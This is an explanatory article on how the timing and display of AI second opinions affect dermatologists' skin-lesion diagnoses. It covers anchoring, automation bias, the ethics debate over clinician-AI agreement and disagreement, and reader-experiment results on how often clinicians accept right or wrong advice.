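# Showing dermatologists an AI second opinion without anchoring them: interface design for skin-lesion diagnosis

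## How skin lesions are diagnosed and where an AI opinion enters

A skin lesion is any spot, patch or growth that differs from the skin around it. Most lesions are harmless, but a few are cancers. The one clinicians most fear missing is melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells. An early melanoma can look much like a benign mole, or nevus, and dermatologists tell the two apart mainly by eye. Software that classifies images of lesions can now give dermatologists a second opinion. The value of that opinion depends both on the software's accuracy and on whether clinicians follow its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. When and how the screen presents an answer can affect whether they do.

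### The skin check

A skin check starts with the clinician asking whether a lesion is new, whether it has changed, itched or bled, and whether the patient or a close relative has had melanoma. The clinician then looks over the skin with the naked eye. The best-known warning signs are abbreviated as ABCDE: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter above 6 mm, and evolution over time. Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, also describes the "ugly duckling" method, which compares each mole with the patient's other moles to find the odd one. If all of a patient's moles look slightly strange and none stands out, their appearance is less worrying.

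Clinicians examine lesions that stand out with dermoscopy, which uses a lit magnifying lens to show structures below the surface. According to *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, adding dermoscopy to the ordinary examination raised the share of melanomas that clinicians recognised from 70.5% to 82.6%. However, dermoscopy and any software that works from its images can help only with lesions that someone has chosen to examine.

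The clinician then decides what to do:

- leave the lesion alone and reassure the patient;
- monitor it, by photographing it and comparing a new image some months later; or
- biopsy it, by removing some or all of the lesion for a pathologist to examine under a microscope.

Doctors monitor skin lesions because some melanomas have no telltale features at first. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 206 melanomas. Of those that doctors found during monitoring, 59.2% had not developed the usual signs and could be detected only by comparing the new image side by side with the earlier one. A classifier that receives a single image cannot make that comparison.

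### Two errors of unequal cost

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or program classifies as cancer. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that the reader or program classifies as benign. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

*Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type* (Chen, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) pooled 100 studies. For melanoma, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3%. Inexperienced dermatologists had 78.0% and 69.5%, and primary care physicians had 49.5% and 91.3%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, can hide missed melanomas, which are the most important error. It was about 74% for inexperienced dermatologists and 70% for primary care physicians, even though the primary care physicians missed about half of the melanomas.

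A missed melanoma can spread, which makes treatment far more expensive. *Comparative Analysis of Diagnostic Techniques for Melanoma Detection* puts the cost of treatment at $4,648 for a melanoma still confined to the outermost layer of skin and about $159,808 for one at stage IV, the most advanced. An unneeded biopsy does much less harm, but *Clinical Perspective of 3D Total Body Photography for Early Detection* lists scarring, expense, anxiety and lost work as consequences.

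Clinicians therefore accept many false alarms. Under UK guidance, described in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners should make an urgent referral once the chance of cancer reaches 3%, so about 97 of every 100 patients at that threshold do not have it. Specialists are more selective, and removed 5.3 lesions for each melanoma they found under standard care in a randomised trial, *Effect of Reflectance Confocal Microscopy for Suspect Lesions on Diagnostic Accuracy*.

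Dermatologists apply the same caution to AI advice. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they had thought benign if an AI suggested it was malignant. If they suspected cancer and the AI suggested the lesion was benign, 73% said the AI's answer would not make them less likely to biopsy.

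Kittler argues that within a few decades melanoma diagnosis has gone from finding too few cases to finding too many, including very early melanomas whose danger to the patient is unknown. An AI that only pushed clinicians towards more biopsies would add to this overdiagnosis.

### Recognising a pattern and checking features

Dermatologists read a dermoscopy image in two ways. They may recognise the overall pattern at a glance, as people recognise a face, or they may score named features, such as the pigment network, dots, streaks and blue-white areas, against a checklist. Psychologists describe a similar split in reasoning generally, between fast, automatic recognition and slow, deliberate analysis.

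The slow method is not always better. Pham and colleagues describe a test in which 175 readers judged 677 lesions on the palms and soles, and a checklist did no better than unaided pattern recognition. Researchers also disagree about how much harm fast thinking does. According to *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, some blame most diagnostic errors on the biases of quick reasoning, while others blame gaps in knowledge, which slowing down would not fill.

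A known weakness of fast recognition is that a clinician may mistake a melanoma for the nevus it resembles and, having a plausible answer, stop looking. Routine can make this worse because most of the lesions a clinician sees are benign.

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) tested how the rarity of melanoma affects diagnosis. In the study, 803 users of an image-labelling app sorted skin lesions into melanoma and nevus in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up half the images in some blocks and a fifth in others. When the app told users after each image whether they had been right, they missed a larger share of melanomas in the blocks where melanoma was rare, and their reluctance to call a lesion melanoma carried over into the next block. Without feedback, the effect disappeared. Clinics fall between the feedback and no-feedback conditions, because doctors get pathology reports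 on the lesions they remove but usually not on those they leave in place.

The previous lesion can also influence a diagnosis. In *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 750,000 answers from the same kind of app, most of them by medical students. Answers were biased towards the previous image when the two images were moderately similar, which cut sensitivity by up to 5.4% and raised the error rate by up to 4.1%. Both studies used quick two-way choices on a phone, with no patient in the room, so the effects may differ in size in a clinic.

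### What the software takes in and puts out

A classifier for skin lesions usually takes one dermoscopy image. Some also take an ordinary photograph, the patient's age or the lesion's location on the body. The program returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) uses the example of a widely used 2018 research challenge, whose list has seven diagnoses, including melanoma, nevus and basal cell carcinoma, a common and slower-growing skin cancer. A screen may show all the scores, only the top diagnosis, or just a warning.

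Someone has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a warning. In PROVE-AI, a study of 603 lesions in real patients, researchers set it to catch about 95% of melanomas. Pham and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%, meaning the program flagged about 92 of the 95 melanomas and about 318 of the 508 other lesions. Its balanced accuracy was 67%, close to that of the primary care physicians in Chen and colleagues' analysis, but the physicians had lower sensitivity and higher specificity. A clinician who sees only the word "suspicious" cannot tell whether the program tends to miss melanomas or to flag other lesions.

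Because the program chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, it may return a confident answer even when the patient has a disease that was absent from its training. Pham and colleagues note that the best program in a 2019 challenge fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy on familiar images to 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in clinics.

The answer can reach the clinician at three points:

- Before the clinician looks, for example when software sorts a queue of images and puts suspicious ones at the top.
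- During the judgement, with the answer beside the image. In one phase of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), participants saw "nevus" or "melanoma" from the AI next to each lesion as they made their own diagnosis.
- After the clinician has committed to a view. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, dermatologists wrote down their own estimate of the chance of melanoma, from 0 to 100%, before they saw the program's score.

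A workflow is AI-first if the clinician can already see the AI's answer when first judging the lesion, and human-first if the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing it. The order matters because whichever answer comes first may influence later judgments.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Suppose a patient has a brown mole on the back that is an early melanoma. Most of it shows the even pigment network of a nevus, but one edge has a small blue-grey area. The software shows its diagnosis, "nevus", on the screen from the start.

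Anchoring happens when the first answer a person sees or forms pulls their final answer towards it. For example, a clinician anchored by the software's benign reading examines the whole mole, notices a blue-grey area and becomes more worried, but not enough to order the biopsy they would have ordered without seeing that reading.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. Here the clinician relies on the software's label, "nevus", glances at the mole and moves on without considering the blue-grey area.

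Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to discount evidence against it. For example, a clinician who already believes a mole is benign focuses on its even pigment network and attributes a blue-grey area to an old injury.

Anchoring and confirmation bias can occur together. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes how a doctor who fixes on one early feature may then gather only the facts that fit it. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that the distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A delay or a set of alternative diagnoses may weaken anchoring, while confirmation bias usually needs a deliberate search for contrary evidence. They add that an experiment cannot separate the two unless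 it records what clinicians suspected before they saw the suggestion. They also point out that an anchor can help, since a doctor who starts from an accurate figure for how common a disease is tends to estimate its probability better.

Clinicians can also anchor on their own first impression. A clinician may look at a mole, think "nevus" within a second, and hold to that view even when the software's answer is "melanoma". *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), which presents a prototype interface for skin-cancer diagnosis, makes the related observation that people may fixate on particular pieces of evidence at first sight without checking what the AI has extracted. Withholding the software's answer keeps clinicians from anchoring on it, but they may still anchor on their own first impression.

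### How good the AI now is

How much an AI opinion matters depends on how often the software is right and how often the clinician would have been right without it. Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues published a large comparison of physicians and AI in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. Thomas said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier comparisons had been rather unfair to physicians because the tests did not resemble a real consultation. His team used 1,117 cases, including rare tumours and many harmless lookalikes, and each case came with photographs and a patient history. The 652 physicians judged sets of 100 cases and chose among nine diagnostic categories.

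| Reader or program | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| Early neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopy image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |

PanDerm is a recent model trained on more than two million skin images. The abstract of *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* on cancer.fr reports that the image-only version matched physicians with three to ten years' experience. The model performed worse when given extra information. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives the researchers' likely explanation, which is that the test photographs were more complex than the training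 ones. Most of the readers were French and few of the patients had dark skin, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

The order changed on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for the image-only model and 0.65 for the physicians. The model's specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. It rarely flagged a benign lesion as malignant, but it missed about three in ten cancers, more than the most experienced physicians did.

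Other results vary with the test and the software. A 2026 meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies, summarised in The ASCO Post's *AI Shows Dermatologist-Level Accuracy in Melanoma Diagnosis but Needs Validation*, found almost no difference between dermatologists and AI in diagnosing melanoma. Dermatologists had 78.6% sensitivity and 75.2% specificity, while AI had 80.9% and 75.6%. General-purpose models do less well. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 biopsied lesions. Each chose the correct diagnosis from six options in 42% of cases, compared with 62% for an image network of 2015 design that Lynch had retrained on skin images.

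If the physicians in Anriot's study had copied the image-only model, those in their first year would have gained about 13 percentage points, while those with more than ten years' experience would have lost two. If they had copied the early network instead, every group would have done worse.

Physicians can do more with a second opinion than copy it, though. The experts were wrong on about 26 cases in 100 and the model on about 28, so unless the model missed every case that the experts missed, it was right on some of them. Anriot and colleagues compared physicians with software but did not test them together, so their figures cannot show whether a physician would have recognised the cases where the model was right. Even so, McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the team as suggesting that AI could act as a safety net for novices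 and give experts "a systematic second reading" that catches slips from fatigue or inattention.

A more specific proposal builds on that suggestion by having the software show its reasons along with its answer, and by giving that answer no more visual weight on the screen than the clinician's own diagnosis or the competing ones. Such a second opinion could add to the clinician's first impression and interrupt the routine of seeing one benign mole after another, while leaving the judgement to the clinician. For this to work, clinicians must change their minds when they are wrong and the software is right, and keep their diagnosis when they are right and the software is wrong. A screen that only makes them follow the software more often will correct more mistakes but also overturn more correct diagnoses.

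## The argument about what agreement and disagreement with an AI show

Since 2021, ethicists and health researchers have argued, mainly in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, about what a physician should do when an AI second opinion matches their diagnosis and when it does not. Part of the argument is about who is responsible for a mistake. The rest depends on how often the physician and the AI are both wrong when they agree.

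### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) begin with disagreement between two doctors. Because both are experts of equal standing, the doctor in charge cannot simply dismiss the other's diagnosis. They exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide they need more evidence. Software cannot exchange reasons in this way. Kempt and Nagel argue that even when it indicates which features drove its answer, the physician still has to interpret those features and supply the reasons. A physician whose diagnosis differs from the AI's must therefore either adopt the AI's diagnosis, which they cannot confirm, or reject it without being able to explain why.

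They compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. The physician in charge could not just adopt the dead colleague's view, because nobody would be left to answer for it.

Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement". The physician may go ahead if the AI confirms their diagnosis, but another physician must give an opinion if the AI contradicts it. The AI's answer has to deviate "too far" from the physician's to trigger the rule, but Kempt and Nagel give no threshold. This makes the rule hard to apply to software that returns probabilities. If a dermatologist puts the chance of melanoma at 10% and the program puts it at 25%, it is unclear whether they disagree enough to require another opinion.

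The rule assumes that physicians use the AI only after doing their own diagnostic work. Kempt and Nagel want this order and accept that the software will then save less time. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they predict that some physicians will look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. As remedies, they suggest a "merely reactive" system and an appeal to professional ethics.

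### The objection that agreement also needs a reason

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement, like disagreement, calls for justification. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out only by comparing reasons. A physician cannot compare reasons with an opaque program, so its agreement is as hard to interpret as its disagreement.

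If so, Jongsma and Sand continue, the rule of disagreement should require another human opinion in every case, and the AI would make diagnosis slower. They present this as a reason to reject the rule, though later contributors often describe them as recommending another human opinion in every case. They suggest instead making the software more interpretable and training physicians to oversee it. They also grant that opacity matters less in relatively simple visual tasks, such as skin cancer diagnosis.

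The argument shows that a physician and an AI can agree on a wrong diagnosis, and that the physician needs some grounds for relying on their agreement. It does not show that physicians should check agreements as much as disagreements, because that depends on how often errors occur in each.

### False confirmation and false conflict

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, took up that question of frequency. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI, which shows grounds for its answers.) They sort cases by who is right before the clinician decides whether to switch:

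| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct agreement | True conflict |
| **AI wrong** | False conflict | False confirmation |

In a false conflict, the AI disagrees with a clinician who is right, and the clinician may give up a correct diagnosis. In a false confirmation, the AI agrees with a clinician who is wrong. If a dermatologist and the software both answer "nevus" for the mole with the blue-grey area described earlier, nothing on the screen prompts a second look, and the patient goes home with a melanoma. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider false confirmation more worrying because it is so hard to detect.

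The evidence for this argument comes from an experiment in Rosenbacke's *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Eleven physicians each judged ten children with possible recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with an AI's answer, then with an explanation added. Rosenbacke set the AI to be wrong in 40% of cases, and 22% of all diagnoses were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a physician's wrong diagnosis. The physicians accepted these confirmations without question, and the explanations led them to question the diagnosis in only one case out of 48. The 22% is inflated because the AI was wrong so often. The physicians' readiness to accept agreement is more informative, particularly since committing to a diagnosis first did not lead them to recheck it when the AI agreed.

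Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found a similar tendency in 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. When the AI's estimate was close to their own wrong first estimate and erred in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in their final answer, and their own had 0.25. When the AI's estimate was further away, it had a weight of 0.43, and their own had 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI matched them. The analysis included only readings that ended in a wrong answer, which may exaggerate the contrast.

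In a false confirmation, the AI agrees with a wrong diagnosis that the clinician has already made, so the extra harm comes from added confidence. A dermatologist with a slight doubt about a mole might have photographed it again in three months or shown it to a colleague, but may do neither after the AI agrees. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that false confirmations would plausibly reduce diagnostic accuracy by between 5% and 30%, but this counts mistakes that the clinician would have made alone.

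### What agreement is worth

Suppose a clinician and an AI each classify 1,000 lesions as melanoma or nevus without seeing the other's answers. The clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong on a lesion the AI gets wrong than on one it gets right.

- Both are right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of lesions, or 680.
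- Both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, or 30. With only two answers available, they then agree.
- Only the AI is right on 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%, or 170.
- Only the clinician is right on 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%, or 120.

The dermatologist and the AI agree on 710 lesions and are both wrong on 30 of them (about 4%). They disagree on 290, and the AI is right on 170 of those (about 59%).

These figures support much of Kempt and Nagel's position. The clinician's chance of being wrong is 20% before the AI gives its opinion, about 4% if the AI agrees, and 59% if it disagrees. But a clinician who always deferred to the AI would abandon a correct diagnosis in 41% of disagreements.

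Rosenbacke and colleagues use the same multiplication to estimate how often false confirmations occur. Their highest estimate, 30%, is for an AI that is right 40% of the time and a physician who is right 50% of the time. In a choice between melanoma and nevus, random guessing would be as accurate as that physician and more accurate than that AI. When both are right 80% of the time, the estimate in their table is 4%.

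### When both miss the same lesions

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. An early melanoma that lacks the usual features looks like a nevus to a dermatologist and probably to a program too. Training may also give them errors in common. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an argument by Grote and Berens that a dermatologist might reasonably defer to a skin cancer classifier because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But a program that learned from dermatologists' opinions may also have learned their mistakes, which would make its agreement with another dermatologist less informative.

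In the table, the clinician's accuracy stays at 80% and the AI's at 85%, and only the number of lesions both get wrong changes.

| Lesions both get wrong, per 1,000 | Agreements | Share of agreements that are wrong | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent errors) | 710 | 4.2% | 290 | 59% |
| 45 | 740 | 6.1% | 260 | 60% |
| 90 | 830 | 10.8% | 170 | 65% |
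| 150 (the most possible) | 950 | 15.8% | 50 | 100% |

As the clinician's and the AI's errors overlap more, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct. A clinic that tracked only the agreement rate would see it rise from 71% to 95% and might conclude that the software was working well, even though the number of clinician errors the AI could correct had fallen from 170 to 50.

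Data on skin lesions show some overlap between the AI's errors and clinicians' errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported overall accuracy in a melanoma experiment. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024) commented on that experiment in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*. They lacked the full data, so they multiplied the AI's error rate of 19.6% by the clinicians' 33.8% to estimate that both were wrong in 6.6% of readings.

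Three of the experiment's researchers then published the counts in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024). Clinician and AI were both wrong in 150 of 1,508 readings (9.9%), one and a half times the estimate. They agreed in 1,003 readings, so about 15% of their agreements were wrong. The clinicians were wrong in 51% of the readings where the AI was wrong and in 30% of those where it was right. Readers who work separately can still find the same lesions hard, although Wies and colleagues describe the two sets of answers as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without AI advice. In the worked example, one and a half times as many shared errors would mean 45 instead of 30, as in the table's second row.

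The comment also discussed false conflict. The 15 clinicians who at least matched the AI's accuracy when working alone averaged 87.3%. Their average fell to 77.1% with the AI's answer and 81.5% with explanations added. The least accurate quarter of clinicians rose from 50.3% to 66.6% with the AI's answer and 65.9% with explanations added. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the strongest readers gave up correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them. Chance probably accounts for part of both changes, because each clinician judged only about 14 lesions per phase, and groups picked for high or low scores in one phase would tend to score closer to the average in the next.

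The comment suggests replacing yes/no decisions with more complex diagnoses. With a longer list of possible diagnoses, two readers who are both wrong can give different answers. If the clinician calls a melanoma a nevus and the AI calls it a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless waxy growth), the mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong. A screen that reduced both answers to "benign" would hide the mismatch.

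### Why the clinician has to answer first

A second opinion is informative only to the extent that it could have differed from the first. A clinician who copied the AI every time would agree with it on all 1,000 lesions and be wrong about 150 of them. The AI alone has the same error rate, so their agreement would add no information about whether a diagnosis is correct.

Partial copying causes much of the same harm. Suppose the clinician sees the AI's answer first, adopts it without further thought for half of the lesions, and judges the rest independently. The clinician's accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5% because the AI is slightly more accurate. But comparing their answers now reveals fewer errors, since wrong agreements have tripled from 30 to 90 and disagreements have halved from 290 to 145.

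Automation bias can do similar damage even when people don't copy the AI outright. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave AI predictions too little weight overall, so the same person may neglect their own checking and still underuse the AI's advice.

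Recording a diagnosis first protects the clinician's initial answer from the AI's influence, but the clinician and the AI can still make the same mistakes because a lesion is hard or their training overlaps. The final diagnosis is not independent, because the clinician makes it after seeing both answers. A clinic therefore has to keep the first answer to judge how informative the AI's agreement is. The AI's answer is also not independent if the software receives the clinician's suspected diagnosis before it responds.

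### What each rule catches and what it costs

The same example can test the proposed rules. Suppose that the extra physician is also right 80% of the time and works without seeing the earlier answers, and that all the errors are independent.

| Rule | Extra opinions per 1,000 lesions | Wrong agreements the extra physician disputes (of 30) | Right agreements the extra physician disputes (of 680) |
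|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on disagreement | 290 | 0 | 0 |
| Also audit one agreement in ten | 361 | about 2 | about 14 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 24 | 136 |

Asking an extra physician only when the clinician and AI disagree works well here. The physician settles 232 of the 290 disagreements correctly, for a total of 912 correct diagnoses, compared with 800 for the clinician alone and 850 for the AI alone. Of the 88 remaining errors, 58 come from disagreements the physician settled incorrectly and 30 from agreements that nobody checked. If the clinician and AI shared 90 errors instead of 30, most of the remaining errors would come from agreements, with 90 from agreements and 34 from disagreements. Whether agreement is more dangerous than disagreement therefore depends on how many errors the clinician and AI share.

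Always asking an extra physician requires 710 more opinions. That physician disputes 160 agreements but is right in only 24 of those cases. If the majority decides, the original pair outvotes the extra physician every time, so the total stays at 912. The additional opinions help only if a dispute leads to a further step, such as a discussion or a biopsy.

Real readers are also less independent than assumed. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, tested a similar rule among humans. They had 187 pathologists classify biopsies from a set of 240 pigment-cell lesions into five grades of severity, then combined the answers by computer. A second pathologist read every case, and a third read those on which the first two differed. Misclassification fell only from 47.9% to 44.8%. The share of lesions graded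 too severely halved, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share graded too mildly stayed at about 42%, because a majority vote repeats an error that most readers make. The set contained an unusually high proportion of severe lesions, and the pathologists never discussed a case, so second opinions may do better in practice.

The same study supports asking for second opinions more selectively. The pathologists wanted one on 43.4% of their readings, and getting one only in those cases reduced misclassification to 45.5%, about three-quarters of the improvement from always asking. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose asking another human after either agreement or disagreement, depending on the uncertainty, the medical stakes and the patient's wishes. They suggest adding reminders that an AI's confirmation can be wrong, though they knew of no test of such reminders. Since agreement tends to raise confidence,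 a clinic that relies on clinicians' doubts should record them before showing the AI's answer.

Randomly auditing one agreement in ten would recheck only about three of the 30 wrong ones. But if the clinic learns the true diagnoses, it could use the audits over time to estimate how often agreements are wrong, which it can't work out from accuracy figures alone.

Pozzi and colleagues argue against any standing rule for handling disagreements between a clinician and an AI. Consulting another physician takes time and may produce a different answer again. Disagreement can also be a useful sign that the case is uncertain. They would let the clinician reconsider, gather more evidence, repeat a test or choose a middle course. Their main example is a patient with a blood clot in the lung, who needs a prompt decision. A dermatologist usually has more time and can biopsy or monitor the lesion.

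Those options also limit which agreements need auditing. A biopsy can correct the error when the clinician and the AI wrongly agree that a lesion is malignant, but when they wrongly agree that it is benign, there is usually no pathology report. Audits should therefore concentrate on lesions that both judged benign, especially those where the clinician had recorded some doubt. Monitoring such a lesion may reveal more than asking another physician to judge the same image, although it delays treatment if the lesion is a melanoma.

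## Reader experiments: what dermatologists do with right and wrong advice

In reader studies, clinicians diagnose stored images for which researchers already know the true diagnosis. The researchers count how often clinicians correct a wrong diagnosis after seeing AI advice, and how often they abandon a right one. These rates vary widely. In an experiment with 223 dermatologists, participants corrected only one in ten of the mistakes that the AI's advice could have corrected. The 12 dermatologists in an earlier experiment corrected almost half, but when the AI was wrong, they also gave up about four in ten of their right answers.

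### Judging twice

The usual study design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from each other. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* traces it to "judge-advisor" experiments, in which a judge receives advice and decides what to do with it.

In one type of reader experiment on skin lesions, the clinician looks at an image and records a diagnosis, sees the AI's answer, and then records a final diagnosis.

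To measure how much clinicians rely on AI advice, a study needs to record their own answer before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a clinician's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the final answer came from the advice or from the clinician's own judgement. Reliance can be detected only when the first answer and the advice differ.

Researchers then need a way to score what happened. One measure in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) is the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. Where people answer on a scale, researchers can use the weight of advice:

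weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a dermatologist rates a mole at 70 on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The AI rates it at 20, and the dermatologist then changes their rating to 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 70) / (20 − 70) = 0.2, so the dermatologist moved a fifth of the way towards the AI's rating. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, 1 means the dermatologist adopted the AI's rating, and a negative weight means the dermatologist moved away from it.

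The formula gives misleading results when the first answer is close to the advice. A dermatologist who starts at 78, sees an AI rating of 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 2 for a shift of four points. The formula also doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so a move towards a missed melanoma scores the same as a move towards a correct diagnosis.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that take correctness into account:

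- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

A clinician who used advice perfectly would score 100% both on switching to the AI's answer when it was right and on keeping their own when the AI was wrong. One who always copied the AI would score 100% and 0%, one who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%, and one who switched in a random three out of ten disagreements would score about 30% and 70%. The last three don't distinguish good advice from bad, and each one's two scores add up to 100%. A sum above 100% therefore means that clinicians switched more readily when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

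### What 223 dermatologists did with 24 lesions

Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited dermatologists mainly through the German professional association's mailing list. They averaged 15.5 years of experience. Each rated 24 lesion images on a slider from 0 to 100, saw an AI rating on a second slider, and could then adjust their own rating.

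Küper used a simulated AI whose advice was right for 19 of the 24 lesions and wrong for the other five. Küper told participants at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, but they did not learn which advice was wrong until they had finished.

The 5,352 pairs of answers fall into eight patterns:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
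| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |

The dermatologists' first answers were right 3,422 times (63.9% of the total) and their final answers 3,476 times (64.9%), each summed over four rows. They gained 142 right answers (139 + 3) and lost 88 (82 + 6), for a net gain of 54, or about 1 percentage point.

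The dermatologists mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), a measure called relative AI reliance. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%), which is called relative self-reliance.

This protected them from most of the wrong advice but lost them far more right answers than it saved. The AI's advice was right in 4,237 cases, so dermatologists who simply copied it would have got 761 more cases right than they did. In 4,806 cases, or 90%, either the dermatologist's first answer or the advice was right. The final answers were right in 1,330 fewer cases than that, and nearly all of the shortfall came from the 1,245 cases in which dermatologists did not take correct advice. They left a mistake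 uncorrected despite correct advice about 15 times for each time they gave up a right answer because of wrong advice.

The two reliance scores add up to slightly less than 100%. Dermatologists switched in 10% of the cases where switching would have helped and in 14% of the cases where it would have done harm. They still corrected more mistakes than they introduced, because they had more than twice as many chances to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

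Küper reads the data more favourably. The average weight of advice was higher for correct than for incorrect advice, which suggests that the dermatologists could tell them apart to some extent. But the difference was small, and both averages round to 0.1.

### How the scoring and the simulated errors affect the result

The way Küper scored the slider may explain part of the conflict between these measures. Only ratings from 1 to 40 counted as right for a benign lesion, and only ratings from 61 to 100 for a malignant one, so a rating in the middle always counted as wrong.

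Scoring answers only as right or wrong can count a harmful shift and miss a helpful one of the same size. Suppose two dermatologists each give the AI's advice a weight of 0.2 on a benign lesion. One starts at 35, sees a wrong AI rating of 80 and moves to 44, which counts as a change from right to wrong. The other starts at 65, sees a correct AI rating of 20 and moves to 56, which still counts as wrong.

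The 1,245 cases of correct advice not taken may therefore include some in which the dermatologist moved towards the AI's answer, but not far enough to count as accepting it. The scoring also treats a rating of 50 as a mistake, although a dermatologist who was that unsure in a clinic could photograph the lesion again later or biopsy it.

The AI's errors were also artificial. Küper chose the five misclassified lesions at random, whereas a real classifier tends to fail on lesions that are hard to classify. Wrong advice is easier to reject on an easy lesion, so random selection could make clinicians look more resistant to bad advice than they would be in practice. These five lesions were harder than the others, though, as the dermatologists' first answers were right in 51% of the cases with wrong advice and 67% of the rest.

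The display gave the dermatologists little help in spotting the AI's errors. The AI's rating fell at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, whether it was right or wrong, so its apparent confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The display also showed no patient history or explanation of the AI's answer.

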